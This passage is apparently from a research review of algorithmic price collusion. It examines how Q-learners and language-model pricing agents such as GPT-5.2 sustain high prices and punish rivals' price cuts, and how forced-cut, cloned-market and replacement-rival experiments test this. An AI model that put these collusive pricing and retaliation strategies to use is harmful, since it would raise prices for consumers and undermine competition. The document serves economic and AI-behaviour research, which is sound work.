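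Calvano and colleagues had already reported much the same result, with prices reaching their long-run level from every starting point in 92 percent of sessions. In the example they mapped in detail, prices first moved to a low level from wherever they started and then climbed, taking six periods on average and at most 18. They saw this as a strength because the agents restarted cooperation even after both had departed from it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude from the same property that the return cannot be evidence of punishment because it would have happened anyway, and they are right on this narrow point.

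They also built a null model to measure how much training contributes. They filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers in the same range as the trained values, then forced price cuts on those pairs. Prices returned exactly to their pre-cut levels in 70 percent of trials with the random pairs, compared with 99 percent with the trained pairs.

A return rate of 70 percent does not require learning, and simple mathematics explains why random tables return so often. If each of 225 situations leads to another one picked at random, the map has 3.3 separate resting points or cycles on average, and two situations chosen at random lead to the same one about two times in three. The random tables had an average of 3.39 resting points or cycles.

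Training did speed up the return, from 14.1 periods for random pairs to 5.1 for trained pairs, and trained pairs more often returned to a high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this speed and placement without selectivity, but they don't compare the depth of the drop. The 15 available prices average 1.70, so a rival resting at 1.78 and following a random table would cut its price by about 0.08 on average, a third of the drop in Calvano and colleagues' sessions. Random tables account for much of the return but not for a price war of that depth.

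The argument also depends on the agents being lookup tables with a limited number of rows. Frick's continuous-price agents need not revisit a situation exactly. In about half of their sessions, a small two-period alternation followed the forced cut and faded as prices settled.

### Whether overshooting is a sign of punishment

Calvano and colleagues rejected the idea that prices were merely drifting back, based on what happens after small cuts. When both firms rest at 1.78 and the experimenter forces one down a single step to 1.74, both charge about 1.55 in the next period, which is much further from the resting price than the forced cut. They argue that this overshooting would be hard to explain in a stable system that mechanically returns to its resting point, but that it "makes perfect sense as part of a punishment".

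The argument rules out a smooth system, such as a ball in a bowl, where a small push fades steadily, but a Q-table is not smooth. As Frick notes, Q-learning treats prices as an unordered set, so nothing in the method makes the row for 1.74 resemble the row for 1.78. In a random table, the price that follows a cut to 1.74 is equally likely to be any of the 15, and eight of those are below 1.74, so a purely mechanical pair would overshoot about half the time. The matching-price rule described above overshoots every time, regardless of which agent moved or in which direction. The problem is clearer after a forced rise, because the rival's price then falls below the resting point even though the disturbance was upward.

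The random table can't reproduce the consistency of the drop to about 1.55. The tables' starting values may partly explain this consistency. Calvano and colleagues set each starting value to the discounted profit that the agent would earn if its rival picked prices at random. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is 1.58 in every situation. So before any learning, the highest-rated price in all 225 rows is about 1.58. Early in training, while the rival is still experimenting heavily, the agent's experience favors roughly the same price. In situations that seldom arise later in training, the highest-rated price could stay close to 1.58.

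It is unclear how much of this starting point survives. Calvano and colleagues estimate that random experimentation updates each entry about 20 times, which reduces the starting value's weight to 3 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that many entries away from the usual path still reflect their starting values or a handful of observations. In any case, leftover values could explain only the drop. If every row except the resting one still held 1.58, both firms would charge 1.58 forever after a disturbance, so the agents must have learned the climb back. Forcing the same cuts with different starting values would show whether those values affect the depth of the price war.

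### What one path leaves untested

Den Boer and colleagues' objection, that non-collusive strategies can generate the same pattern, applies even to a pair that passes these controls. A forced cut follows the two policies along a single path, which might pass through six of the 225 situations, and doesn't show how the agents would respond in the rest. A pair could respond to a cut to 1.62 with a price war that makes the cut unprofitable, but ignore a cut to 1.70. Undercutting to 1.70 would then be profitable, and the high price would survive only because neither agent had learned to charge 1.70.

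With two prices, den Boer and colleagues could check all 256 pairs of strategies to find the equilibria. About 53 percent of their simulations ended in pairs that were not equilibria, though prices in those simulations could still be high. With 15 prices, the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits, so checking them all is not feasible.

Calvano and colleagues forced price cuts of every available size, and nearly all of them lost money. This answers only part of the objection, because a firm can also depart from the usual price in several steps. In the published version of their paper (2026), den Boer and colleagues accept that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria, but argue that it takes too long to matter to the firms using it.

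### Cloned markets for language models

The experiment needs more care with language models, because a model that samples its answers may change its price between periods even if nothing unusual has happened. A drop after a forced cut could be a coincidence or part of a decline that had already begun.

Studying ordinary price records isn't enough to tell whether an agent is punishing its rival. Fish and colleagues looked for punishment by estimating how an agent's price depends on its rival's previous price. They found a coefficient of 0.103 for GPT-4 with the profit-goal prompt. Tran and Yu repeated the analysis with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, under an instruction to maximize only the current period's profit. An agent with that goal has no reason to punish its rival, but the coefficient was 0.21.

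Tran and Yu therefore copy the whole market in the middle of a session, including each agent's price history and notes. In the clone, they force one agent to cut its price, either by 10 percent or to its one-period best response. The original continues undisturbed. Both copies use the same random seeds for every later call to the model, so the same prompt should produce the same answer, and the copies should differ only because of the forced cut. With $d$ for the price of the agent that they override and $r$ for its rival's price, the response is

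$$\frac{r_2^{\text{original}} - r_2^{\text{clone}}}{d_1^{\text{original}} - d_1^{\text{clone}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the rival matches the cut in full, and 0 means that it ignores it.

To check the method, they also cloned trading markets without forcing anything. Copies of Qwen3-8B, which ran on their own machines, gave identical answers in 94 to 98 percent of calls. Copies of GPT-5.4-nano, which they could reach only through OpenAI's servers, did so in 23 to 45 percent, because OpenAI does not guarantee that a seed reproduces an answer. The average difference between copies was close to zero for both models, so imperfect seeds make the estimates noisier without biasing them.

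The override still has one flaw. The agent writes its usual note in the period of the forced cut, so the note may describe a different price from the one actually charged. This can't affect the rival's first response, but it may affect the agent's own later behavior, and therefore how much the cut appears to cost.

### How prompted models respond

The table gives the change in the rival's price per unit of the forced price change. Positive numbers mean both prices move in the same direction. The forced cuts and rises are 10 percent, except for the Q-learners' cut, which is to their one-period best response. The figures come from Tran and Yu, who tested price rises on only some of the agents.

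| Agent | Response to a forced cut | Response to a forced rise |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners (second run) | 1.27 ± 0.15 | −1.26 ± 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.01 ± 0.11 | not run |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.42 ± 0.13 | not run |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.23 ± 0.10 | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.10 ± 0.05 |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 ± 0.05 | 0.08 ± 0.04 |
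| OLMo-2-13B | 0.02 ± 0.12 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |

Most of the open models respond less to a price cut than a firm that maximizes current profit would. Their weak response is not collusive restraint, since a rival could undercut them freely. When Qwen3-8B plays against itself, it lowers its price by only 0.09 per unit of a best-response cut. Over seven periods, the cut earns the agent that made it 3.8 times one period's Nash profit. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B mentions price wars or retaliation in about 15 percent of its answers but still follows cuts no further than the baseline.

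Qwen3-32B is a borderline case. It follows a best-response cut by 0.51 per unit, somewhat above the baseline. When prompted to consider only the current period, it still follows by 0.48, so concern for future profit can explain little of the excess.

GPT-5.2 is the only prompted model that clearly enforces. It responds to a 10 percent cut almost three times as strongly as current profit alone would justify (a baseline of 0.37), and part of its lower price persists for several periods. A version instructed to maximize only current profit follows the cut by 0.45 for one period, close to its own baseline of 0.40.

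This evidence comes from 24 forced cuts in eight sessions. The response stays above 0.77 even when each session is treated as a single observation. The best-response test gives a similar average of 1.04, but it is too noisy to exclude the baseline when analyzed by session. The profit results are also inconclusive. The 10 percent cut cost the agent that made it an average of 0.49 of a period's Nash profit, with a margin of error of 0.62.

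Only two of the eight sessions had settled at cartel-like prices. Tran and Yu returned to both and forced six more cuts in each. The rival matched the cuts almost exactly, lowering its price by 0.99 and 1.01 for each unit of the forced cut. In one session, both firms were back at their old price a period later in five of the six trials. In the other, part of the reduction lasted for six periods. The retest shows that GPT-5.2 enforces high prices when it reaches them. Because Tran and Yu chose these two sessions for their high prices, the original eight are a better guide to how often that happens. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and Tran and Yu tested the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only in a trading market.

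Both a copying rule and a planner could match a price cut in full. Forcing a price rise would help narrow down the explanation, because a rule that copies in both directions would follow the rise. In ordinary play, GPT-5.2 lowered its price by 0.44 for each unit its rival cut and raised it by 0.18 for each unit its rival added, but with only eight sessions the difference could easily be due to chance.

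## Replacing the rival with one that does not respond

GPT-5.2 matches a rival's price cut almost exactly, which either a copying rule or a planner could do. Replacing the rival with one that does not respond can help distinguish them. A planner matches the cut because it expects this to make the rival return to the high price, so it should stop matching once it sees that the rival's price no longer depends on the planner's. A copying rule involves no such expectation, so it keeps matching the low price for as long as the rival charges it.

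In this test, the experimenter replaces the agent's usual rival with a program that ignores the agent's prices. This is the pricing version of the contingency degradation test in animals. Existing studies cover parts of the experiment, mostly with replacement rivals that still respond in some way.

### Constant prices, schedules and replays

A constant price is the easiest script for an agent to notice. With a constant price, a short test is also enough for a frozen Q-learner, whose state is just the last pair of prices. Since the rival's price never changes, only the agent's own last price can vary, which leaves 15 possible states. The agent must revisit one of them within 15 periods, and from then on it repeats the same sequence of prices.

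A scheduled rival might cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66 for three periods in every ten, whatever the agent does. An agent that always retaliates will therefore see each cut end soon after it retaliates, just as it would if retaliation worked.

In a replay, the program posts the prices that the old rival charged in an earlier session, so the agent sees only familiar prices. But if the agent's policy is deterministic and the replay begins from the same situation, the agent also repeats its own earlier prices. The replay is then identical to the earlier session, and even a perfect forecaster could not tell it from play against the real rival.

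Schedules and replays therefore need an extra step in which the experimenter overrides the agent's price in some periods, for example by holding it at 1.925 during a few of the rival's cuts. The agent's history then includes cuts that ended without retaliation, from which a planner could learn that retaliating makes no difference.

The agent also needs a memory that can hold this evidence. A frozen Q-learner has a one-period memory. With learning switched on, it would gradually rewrite its table and might stop retaliating, but it would do so through more trial and error, not by revising a forecast. A language model with fixed weights can use the history in its prompt. Tran and Yu's design shows the last 30 periods, so after 30 periods against the new rival, the old rival's reactions have all dropped out of the history, though the agent's notes may preserve them. The test should last at least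 that long, and longer for an agent that has won price wars before, like the planner in the earlier example.

At the end, the experimenter brings back the old rival. If the agent's retaliation faded only because its behavior drifts in long sessions, it should not recover. A planner should start retaliating again, but the experimenter may have to prompt it. When the planner in the example gave up, it estimated the chance of success at 0.40, below the 0.43 at which it retaliates. It would therefore accept every price cut from the restored rival and never learn that retaliation works again. If the experimenter overrides the planner's price to force one successful price war, the estimate rises to 5/11, or 0.45, and the planner retaliates against the next cut without prompting. A threshold rule doesn't need this intervention because it never stopped retaliating.

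### Making retaliation expensive

As the planner example showed, a test is weak when retaliating loses the agent little profit, and the choice of replacement rival can make this problem worse. Suppose the agent punishes price cuts by charging the Nash price, and the new rival stays at 1.60. The agent's best response is 1.53, which earns 0.278 per period, while the Nash price earns 0.274. Ending the punishment would raise profit by about 1 percent and move the price by less than 0.06, so a planner that has stopped punishing looks almost the same as a rule that never stops.

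The table gives the agent's profit per period against rivals with different constant prices, calculated from the standard demand formula.

| Rival's constant price | Best response | Charging the Nash price | Copying the rival | Price war at 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 0.223 (at 1.47) | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.145 |
| 1.60 | 0.278 (at 1.53) | 0.274 | 0.272 | 0.161 |
| 1.75 | 0.343 (at 1.59) | 0.326 | 0.317 | 0.174 |
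| 1.925 | 0.412 (at 1.66) | 0.368 | 0.338 | 0.183 |

A rival that always charges the Nash price cannot separate a punisher, a copier and a current-profit maximizer, because all three would charge 1.473 against it. Higher constant prices separate them better, but a rival at the monopoly price gives the agent nothing to retaliate against. A price of 1.75 is a good compromise for an agent that normally charges 1.81 or more. It is low enough to count as a cut, and high enough that a copier staying at 1.75 earns 8 percent less than it could.

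An agent that gives up on influencing its rival may lower or raise its price, depending on what it was doing before. If it had been copying the rival at 1.75, it should lower its price to 1.59, because it no longer has a reason to avoid undercutting. If it had been punishing at the Nash price, it should raise its price to the same 1.59. An experimenter who only checked whether prices recovered would misread the first case, where the price should fall.

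The choice of rival also affects how many sessions the experiment needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a price difference $\Delta$ between two groups of sessions at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

sessions, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of prices between sessions. If $\sigma$ is 0.10, telling the Nash price from the best response takes about 50 sessions per group with the rival at 1.60, and 11 with the rival at 1.75. More sessions would help the experimenter but not the agent, which would still have only 1 percent of its profit at stake in the first case.

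Retaliation would be easiest to test if agents retaliated with price wars at 1.20, but few trained agents price that low. Q-learners usually punish a price cut by charging about 1.55, which is close to the best response to most cuts.

### Q-learners against scripted rivals

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their 2,048 frozen Q-learners with nine scripted rivals. The agents' price index averaged 0.67 with their training partners and 0.155 against the scripted rivals, ranging from 0.12 against a constant Nash price to 0.22 against a constant monopoly price. A current-profit maximizer would charge 1.47 against the constant Nash price and 1.66 against the constant monopoly price, a difference of 0.41 on the index. The Q-learners' average rose by only 0.10, about a quarter as much.

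Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested the agents for 50 periods against a grim trigger, with both firms starting at the cooperative price. From a random start, the grim trigger would have switched to the Nash price at once and become identical to the constant-Nash rival. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents undercut it, which ended the high prices for good. Four of five agents from a smaller group, trained until their policies were stable, did the same.

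This was an expensive mistake, because permanent punishment costs far more than a single price cut gains. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. Q-learners lack such a model by construction, but the same result would not show that an agent of unknown design lacks one, for two reasons.

Many of the agents may have undercut the grim trigger simply because the game began off path. An agent that normally settles at a price of 1.78 has little experience of periods in which both firms have just charged some other high price, and these agents price low after almost any disturbance.

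An agent may also discover that its rival is a grim trigger too late to use that knowledge. Consider a planner that is unsure whether its rival is a grim trigger or will charge the monopoly price forever. Undercutting in every period gains 1.49 in discounted profit if the rival never reacts, and loses 2.10 if it is a grim trigger. The planner should therefore undercut whenever it puts the chance of an unresponsive rival above 59 percent, but if it is wrong, it cannot restore the high price. A scripted rival that punishes for two periods and then returns to the high price would be a fairer test, because the agent could use what it had learned.

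### Pairing agents with strangers

Experimenters can also replace the rival with an agent trained in a separate run. This agent does respond, but in ways the first agent has not encountered. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso formed 2,000 random pairs of this kind with learning turned off, the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and 7 percent of the pairs priced below the Nash level. The index fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. These agents had therefore learned incompatible ways of reaching that price.

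Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had found the same in a market with 20 possible prices. In training, the profit index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the firms' costs. When agents with frozen policies played against agents they had not trained with, the index fell to about the Nash level and stayed there however long they played. Eschenbaum and colleagues traced the failure to what happens off path. Two of their pairs had reached the same high price. One pair returned to it from every starting point, while the other had several resting points. When they paired one agent from each, the new pair had several resting points, none of which was the old high price.

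They describe this as overfitting, meaning that each policy fits one partner's habits too closely to work with another. This counts against the idea that a Q-learner carries a general punishment strategy from one market to the next. It is weaker evidence about whether the strategy worked as a punishment in the original pair, since a threat that deters one rival may not deter another.

Profits recovered when rematched agents were allowed to keep learning. Calvano and colleagues rematched trained Q-learners and let them continue to update their tables, with random exploration still off. The average profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again. The agents settled at a somewhat lower profit, in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw high profits return, but judged the process too slow to be practical for a firm.

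The speed of recovery depends heavily on the settings. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) gave rematched Q-learners a learning rate of 0.5 and optimistic starting values. Some types of agent reached an index of about 0.70 within 10,000 periods, which is about three months for a seller that updates prices every 15 minutes. A forecaster might need a few dozen periods to learn how a new rival reacts, while an agent that has to rewrite its table entry by entry would be expected to need thousands.

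An agent can also do well against new rivals for reasons unrelated to forecasting. Eschenbaum and colleagues let Q-learners see only their own last price. The agents could not observe how a rival behaved, yet they charged much the same prices when facing new rivals as when facing old ones.

### How the training rival shapes retaliation

Tran and Yu trained two pairs of small language models that show how misleading it can be to infer a purpose from retaliation. The models in the first pair trained against tit-for-tat, and those in the second against a cheater that repeatedly undercut the monopoly price. The two pairs earn the same profits, but only the second matches price cuts.

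Each model in the first pair effectively faces an unresponsive rival, because its copy ignores price cuts. Undercutting by 10 percent would gain 0.39 of a period's Nash profit, but in all three training runs the models kept their price high. They had learned to be deterred from undercutting, and remained deterred even though the rival would not retaliate.

However, a planner might also have failed to undercut. If neither copy ever cuts its price, neither gets any evidence that the other would ignore a cut, and a planner that still expected tit-for-tat would have no reason to try one. The experimenter would have to force a few cuts and leave them in the model's history before its failure to undercut could count as evidence against planning.

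The models in the second pair learned to retaliate against a rival that matching could not influence. The cheater goes back to the monopoly price after a cut whether or not the agent matches it. Only a price war at least 0.1 below both the Nash price and the cheater's own price makes it stop cheating. Matching looks like punishment, but it is profitable because the agent undercuts the cheater one period later. An average cut takes the cheater's price to about 1.59. If the agent copies that price in the next period, when the cheater is back at 1.925, it earns about 0.40 instead of 0.34.

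When two copies of such a model meet, the same habit can make price cuts unprofitable. In Tran and Yu's main example, a model forced to cut its price by 10 percent lost 0.18 of a period's Nash profit, though only four of nine training runs produced pairs that enforced a high price in this way. This enforcement was a by-product of training, which had not rewarded the models for changing a rival's behavior by matching it.

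The models rarely tried a price war, the one form of retaliation that would have worked. Starting one early in a session would earn a model about one period's Nash profit more than matching would. In each of the nine training runs, the model sampled a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a price cut. Q-learners, which try every price, found it in 49 of 50 runs, with 30 times as much experience.

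Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to a price cut with the price war during training, and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The model learned to fight in 30 to 58 percent of its own responses. It did not learn to fight when they forced the same low price in periods without a cut. But three of four models that learned to fight did so only in situations like those where Tran and Yu had forced the war, such as early in a session or after a cut from the monopoly price. This suggests that the models learned to associate a situation with a response, more than they learned what the war achieves.

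These war-trained models would be good subjects for the replacement experiment because their retaliation is costly and it stopped the training rival from cheating. If a rival that keeps cheating despite retaliation took its place, a model that retaliates to stop the cheating should give up, while a model that has only learned when to retaliate should continue.

### Language models against unfamiliar rivals

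Prompted language models could use their memory to detect an unresponsive rival. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) paired such models with several kinds of opponent. Two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with long horizons settled at prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The same model averaged prices 2 percent above that level against a frozen Q-learner and 8 percent above it against one that kept learning. None of the 20 mixed pairs settled within 1,000 periods.

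Keppo and colleagues attribute the failure to incompatible signals. The language model holds its price steady to signal cooperation, but the Q-learner cannot interpret the signal. However, a frozen Q-learner still responds to its rival. It looks up a new price whenever the language model's price changes, and because it was never trained against this partner, its price jumps abruptly. Such a rival might be harder for a forecaster to predict than one that does nothing.

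The model's written reasoning gives mixed evidence on whether it forecasts the rival's prices. In one session it set 1.59 to encourage stability, then decided to lower its price to 1.51 after seeing the Q-learner charge 1.51. It could have revised its forecast or copied the rival's price. The best response to 1.51 is about 1.49, which is too close to 1.51 to tell which it did. Against the Q-learner that kept learning, the model cited "historical data showing that stable pricing fosters cooperation", although that rival's prices had fluctuated throughout. Here the written forecast seems to reflect a general belief about markets more than this rival's past prices.

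Another experiment by Keppo and colleagues unintentionally came closer to using a truly unresponsive rival. One model received both firms' past prices, and the other received only its own. In a representative session, the second model settled at 1.60 and stayed there. The first tried 1.65 in period 7, apparently to test whether its rival would follow, but the rival did not. From period 41 the first model tested 1.55, wrote that its opponent "has consistently maintained a price of $1.60", and eventually settled at 1.55.

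Under the standard demand formula, a price of 1.55 earns 0.277 against a rival at 1.60, which is almost the maximum, while matching the rival earns 0.272. A pure copying rule would have stayed at 1.60. The model also gave up an apparent attempt to lead its rival upward after the rival failed to follow, which is the kind of change the replacement experiment is meant to detect. But this is one illustrative session, the model took dozens of periods to adjust, and the gain was tiny. A forecaster that only predicts a constant price and undercuts it would reach the same price without modeling how its own price affects the rival.

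### People who know they are facing a robot

Experiments with people suggest that an agent can fail a replacement test and still be able to model its rival. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer and told them that it followed a grim trigger strategy. In each round, each player earned 75 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator earned 15. After every round the game continued with a known probability $\delta$, which has the same role as the discount factor.

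Cooperating throughout is worth $75/(1-\delta)$ on average, and defecting throughout is worth $120 + 30\delta/(1-\delta)$. A player who cares only about expected earnings should therefore cooperate in every round when $\delta$ is above 0.5 and defect in every round when it is below. Only 1 to 3 percent of players did so in every game, depending on the group. Allowing for mistakes in one decision out of 20 raised the share to only 3 to 8 percent.

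People's behavior after defecting is more relevant here. Once a player defects, the computer defects in every later round whatever the player does, so it is an unresponsive rival, and the players knew this. Cooperating with it earns 15 instead of 30 and brings no later benefit. Yet between 40 and 54 percent of players did so at least once, and 24 to 34 percent did so in at least three of the 13 games where it mattered. The mistake became less common with experience but never disappeared, and people with higher scores on a short reasoning test made it less often.

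These people could presumably predict what a computer would do when they could see its rule, but many of them did not consistently act on the prediction. Likewise, a language model that keeps matching the prices of an unresponsive rival may correctly forecast the rival's behavior but not use the forecast.

People also differ widely in how they treat a fixed opponent whose strategy they have to work out. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), people set prices against a frozen Q-learner. They knew that their rival was an algorithm but not what strategy it followed. Prices in these two-firm markets were similar to prices between two people, but outcomes varied greatly because the players chose different strategies. There is therefore no single pattern of human behavior that an experimenter could use as the standard for opponent-modeling.

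### Unfamiliar situations and familiar types

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the collapse among strangers as an out-of-distribution failure, meaning that the new partner leads the agent into situations unlike those it trained on. The same can happen with an unresponsive rival. A language model that has only seen rivals adjust their prices may behave oddly after one holds its price at exactly 1.75 for 40 periods, and that behavior would not show why the model retaliated before.

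A second replacement rival can separate the two explanations if it is equally unfamiliar but yields to retaliation, for example by returning to a high price that the agent has not seen before. If the agent's retaliation breaks down against both replacements, unfamiliarity is the likely cause. If it persists against the responsive rival but fades against the unresponsive one, the agent is probably sensitive to whether retaliation works. A replay provides the opposite combination, with familiar prices and no response.

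An agent could also pass the test by applying a ready-made response to a familiar type of rival. A language model has probably read that one should undercut a seller who never reacts and cooperate with one who plays tit-for-tat. If it takes a constant price as a sign of the first type, it may stop retaliating after a few periods without predicting the effect of its own price.

Luo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, different histories before it played new rivals for 50 periods in a market with four possible prices. They left the old prices in its prompt but removed its earlier plans. With no history, the model usually charged the competitive price unless the game began at high prices. After a history of play against tit-for-tat, together with advice to predict the other player's strategy and respond to it, the model earned close to the monopoly profit when its new rival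 was a copy of itself. A history with a cooperative Q-learner had a similar effect, even without the advice.

The model may have assumed that its new rival was the same type as the old one. It may also have continued the pattern in its prompt, since each history ended with ten periods of unchanged prices. The version with the tit-for-tat history did behave differently with different rivals. With some, it restored high prices after long stretches of competition by repeatedly trying the high price. This is more flexible than simple copying, but a standard strategy of persistent cooperation could also produce it.

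To make stock answers less useful, the experimenter can program a rival that fits no well-known type. For example, the rival might cut its price sometimes to 1.66 and sometimes to 1.70, and give way to retaliation only after the cuts to 1.66. The agent becomes equally familiar with both cuts, and general advice about copiers or stubborn sellers does not distinguish them. An agent that forecasts the rival's reactions should learn to retaliate only after cuts to 1.66, provided its history contains enough examples of both. Halfway through the session, the experimenter can swap the roles of the two prices without telling the agent. An agent that forecasts should then gradually reverse its behavior, while one following a fixed rule that happened to fit the first half would keep retaliating after cuts to 1.66, even though the rival no longer gives way.

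## Price cuts of unfamiliar size and length

An agent that has learned to punish one kind of price cut may never have faced one that is much smaller, deeper or longer. Unfamiliar cuts are useful tests because an agent that models its opponent can work out how much punishment each one requires, while an agent with a fixed rule can only extend what it has learned. The test's usefulness depends heavily on which sizes the experimenter picks, because a sound strategy may punish small and large cuts equally, and a simple rule may automatically punish larger cuts more.

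### The least punishment that deters

One period at the Nash price is enough to deter even the most profitable one-period cut from the monopoly price, and most cuts need less. Suppose that after a cut both firms charge a common price $p$ for one period, earn $\pi(p,p)$ each, and then return to the monopoly price. A cut that gained $g$ does not pay if

$$0.95\,\left[0.3375 - \pi(p,p)\right] \ge g$$

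The last column of the table gives the highest price that meets this condition. The other columns show what a copying rule and a current-profit maximizer would charge after the same cut.

| Price after the cut | Gain in that period | Copying rule | Best response | Least punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0.012 | 1.90 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| 1.80 | 0.052 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.63 |
| 1.66 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
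| 1.50 | 0.042 | 1.50 | 1.48 | 1.66 |
| 1.43 | 0.009 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 1.81 |

The gain is largest for a cut to 1.66. Smaller cuts gain less, and so do deeper ones, because a firm that cuts very deeply gives up most of its margin. A cut to 1.43 gains less than a cut to 1.90 and needs even less punishment. A planner that punished only as much as necessary would therefore respond most strongly to medium cuts, whereas a copying rule responds most strongly to the deepest ones.

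The table also shows a weakness in the usual experiment, which forces a cut to the one-period best response. After a cut to 1.66, the least punishment and the current-profit maximizer's price differ by only 0.01. A cut to 1.90 separates all three responses, and a very deep cut separates the least punishment from the other two.

### Q-learners respond alike to most cuts

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learners settle at a price of 1.78, then forced one agent to cut its price by varying amounts. Whatever the size of the cut, the rival lowered its price by about 13 percent, to about 1.55. The agent that had made the cut moved to nearly the same price, so it raised its price by 9 percent after a cut to 1.43 and lowered it by a further 11 percent after a cut to 1.74.

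How far rivals lowered their prices depended more on their resting price than on the size of the cut. Rivals resting at 1.62 lowered their price by 4 to 8 percent, and those resting at 1.97 by 17 to 21 percent. Both groups ended up charging between about 1.49 and 1.64.

This is more punishment than is needed to make most cuts unprofitable. A cut from 1.78 to 1.74 gains about 0.012, and a single period with both firms at 1.72 would cancel that. A period at 1.55 costs about five times the gain. A cut from 1.78 to 1.43 loses money even in the period when the firm makes it, yet the rival still responds with the same 13 percent price cut. The extra punishment makes deterrence reliable. For each combination of resting price and cut that Calvano and colleagues report, between 88 and 100 percent of cuts were unprofitable.

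A planner might also respond the same way to price cuts of any size. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe Dilip Abreu's 1988 theory of optimal punishments, in which any departure from the agreed prices, or from the punishment itself, starts a new punishment phase. One punishment per firm is enough, whatever that firm did, because a punishment harsh enough to deter the most tempting departure also deters the rest. Its harshness costs the firms nothing as long as no one ever carries out the threat. Calvano and colleagues see a resemblance between their Q-learners' behavior and the "stick-and-carrot" strategies in Abreu's earlier work, though the Q-learners' punishment is milder than it could be and their return to high prices is more gradual.

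The argument for ignoring the size of a price cut is weaker when cuts happen by accident, because firms then have to carry out their punishments and both lose profit. Q-learners train amid constant random price cuts, so a planner in their position would have good reason to punish small ones lightly.

The 13 percent is also an average over many sessions, and an average can be flat even when no individual agent's response is. Calvano and colleagues write that the intensity of punishment within a session depends "rather capriciously" on the distance from the resting price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso observed this directly by reading each agent's response to every rival price from its table. These reaction functions had little in common with one another, and their rank correlation with the best-response curve averaged only 0.18.

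That average rules out current-profit maximization as a general description of Q-learners, but it is poor evidence against punishment. Under the rule from the earlier discussion of price rises, a firm charges 1.78 if both prices matched last period and 1.54 otherwise. This rule makes undercutting unprofitable, but its reaction function is flat except for a spike at 1.78, and its rank correlation with the best-response curve is only about 0.12. A threshold rule that charges the Nash price after any rival price in the lower half of the range, and a high price otherwise, has a correlation of about 0.87 without any best-response calculation. The wide spread between agents, from −0.70 to 0.84, is more informative than the average, because agents that had all worked out how to respond to unusual prices would probably not differ so much.

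### Copying agents and small cuts

An agent that copies its rival's last price responds in exact proportion to the cut. Tran and Yu forced cuts of 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent on pairs of small language models that had learned to copy a cheating rival's last price. Seven pairs held a high price. In the first, the 2 and 5 percent cuts gained 0.07 and 0.11 of a period's Nash profit, while the 10 and 20 percent cuts lost 0.06 and 1.22. The 20 percent cut lost at least 0.56 in all seven pairs, and the 10 percent cut lost money in three and gained in four.

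The demand formula explains the threshold. These models charge 2.00, twice their cost and slightly more than the monopoly price. A firm that cuts its price by 5 percent gains 0.23 of a period's Nash profit, then loses 0.21 in the next period if it returns to 2.00 while its rival copies the cut. A 20 percent cut gains less than twice as much (0.42) but loses about four times as much (0.85).

To deter small cuts from 2.00, a planner would have to respond with more than a matching cut. The copying models never do, so whether they enforce the high price depends on the size of the other firm's cut.

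The measured profit also depends on when the experimenter stops counting. In some pairs the two models take turns charging the reduced price, with the firm that cut first charging it in every odd-numbered period. For a 10 percent cut, that firm gains 0.395 in each odd period and loses 0.434 in each even period. At a discount factor of 0.95, it loses 0.18 in total if the alternation continues forever, but gains 0.20 over nine periods, because these include five gains and only four losses.

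The same kind of training can also produce a fixed response. One pair built on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, usually settled at about 1.89. It ignored 2 percent cuts but responded to a 10 percent cut by dropping to about 1.59, the price the model had learned to charge in response to the cheating rival. In most trials it also dropped to that price after a 10 percent rise. The cut seems to act only as a trigger, but a test that used a single size of cut could easily mistake the response for a stronger form of matching.

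GPT-5.2's responses also look proportional on average. Of the model's 16 final written plans that Tran and Yu read, nine contained a rule to match a lower rival price, at least within some range.

One of these plans came from a session in which prices had settled far above the monopoly price. Under the plan, the agent would match any rival price below 2.55 and return to 2.56 once the rival had charged at least 2.55 for two rounds. By the demand formula, each firm earns 0.137 per period at 2.56, less than at the Nash price. If both cut their prices by 10 percent and stayed there, each would earn about 0.243. The plan therefore defends against a change that would raise both firms' profits. The model may have misjudged demand, which it has to infer from past sales, but the example shows that a matching rule can persist after it stops serving its purpose.

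### Carrying a price war into new situations

A more demanding test uses the language models that learned price wars after Tran and Yu forced some into their training. These models had a costly punishment available, so the test can examine when they had learned to use it. Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself, held both prices at either the monopoly level or 2.00 for either two or fifty periods, and then forced a 20 percent cut.

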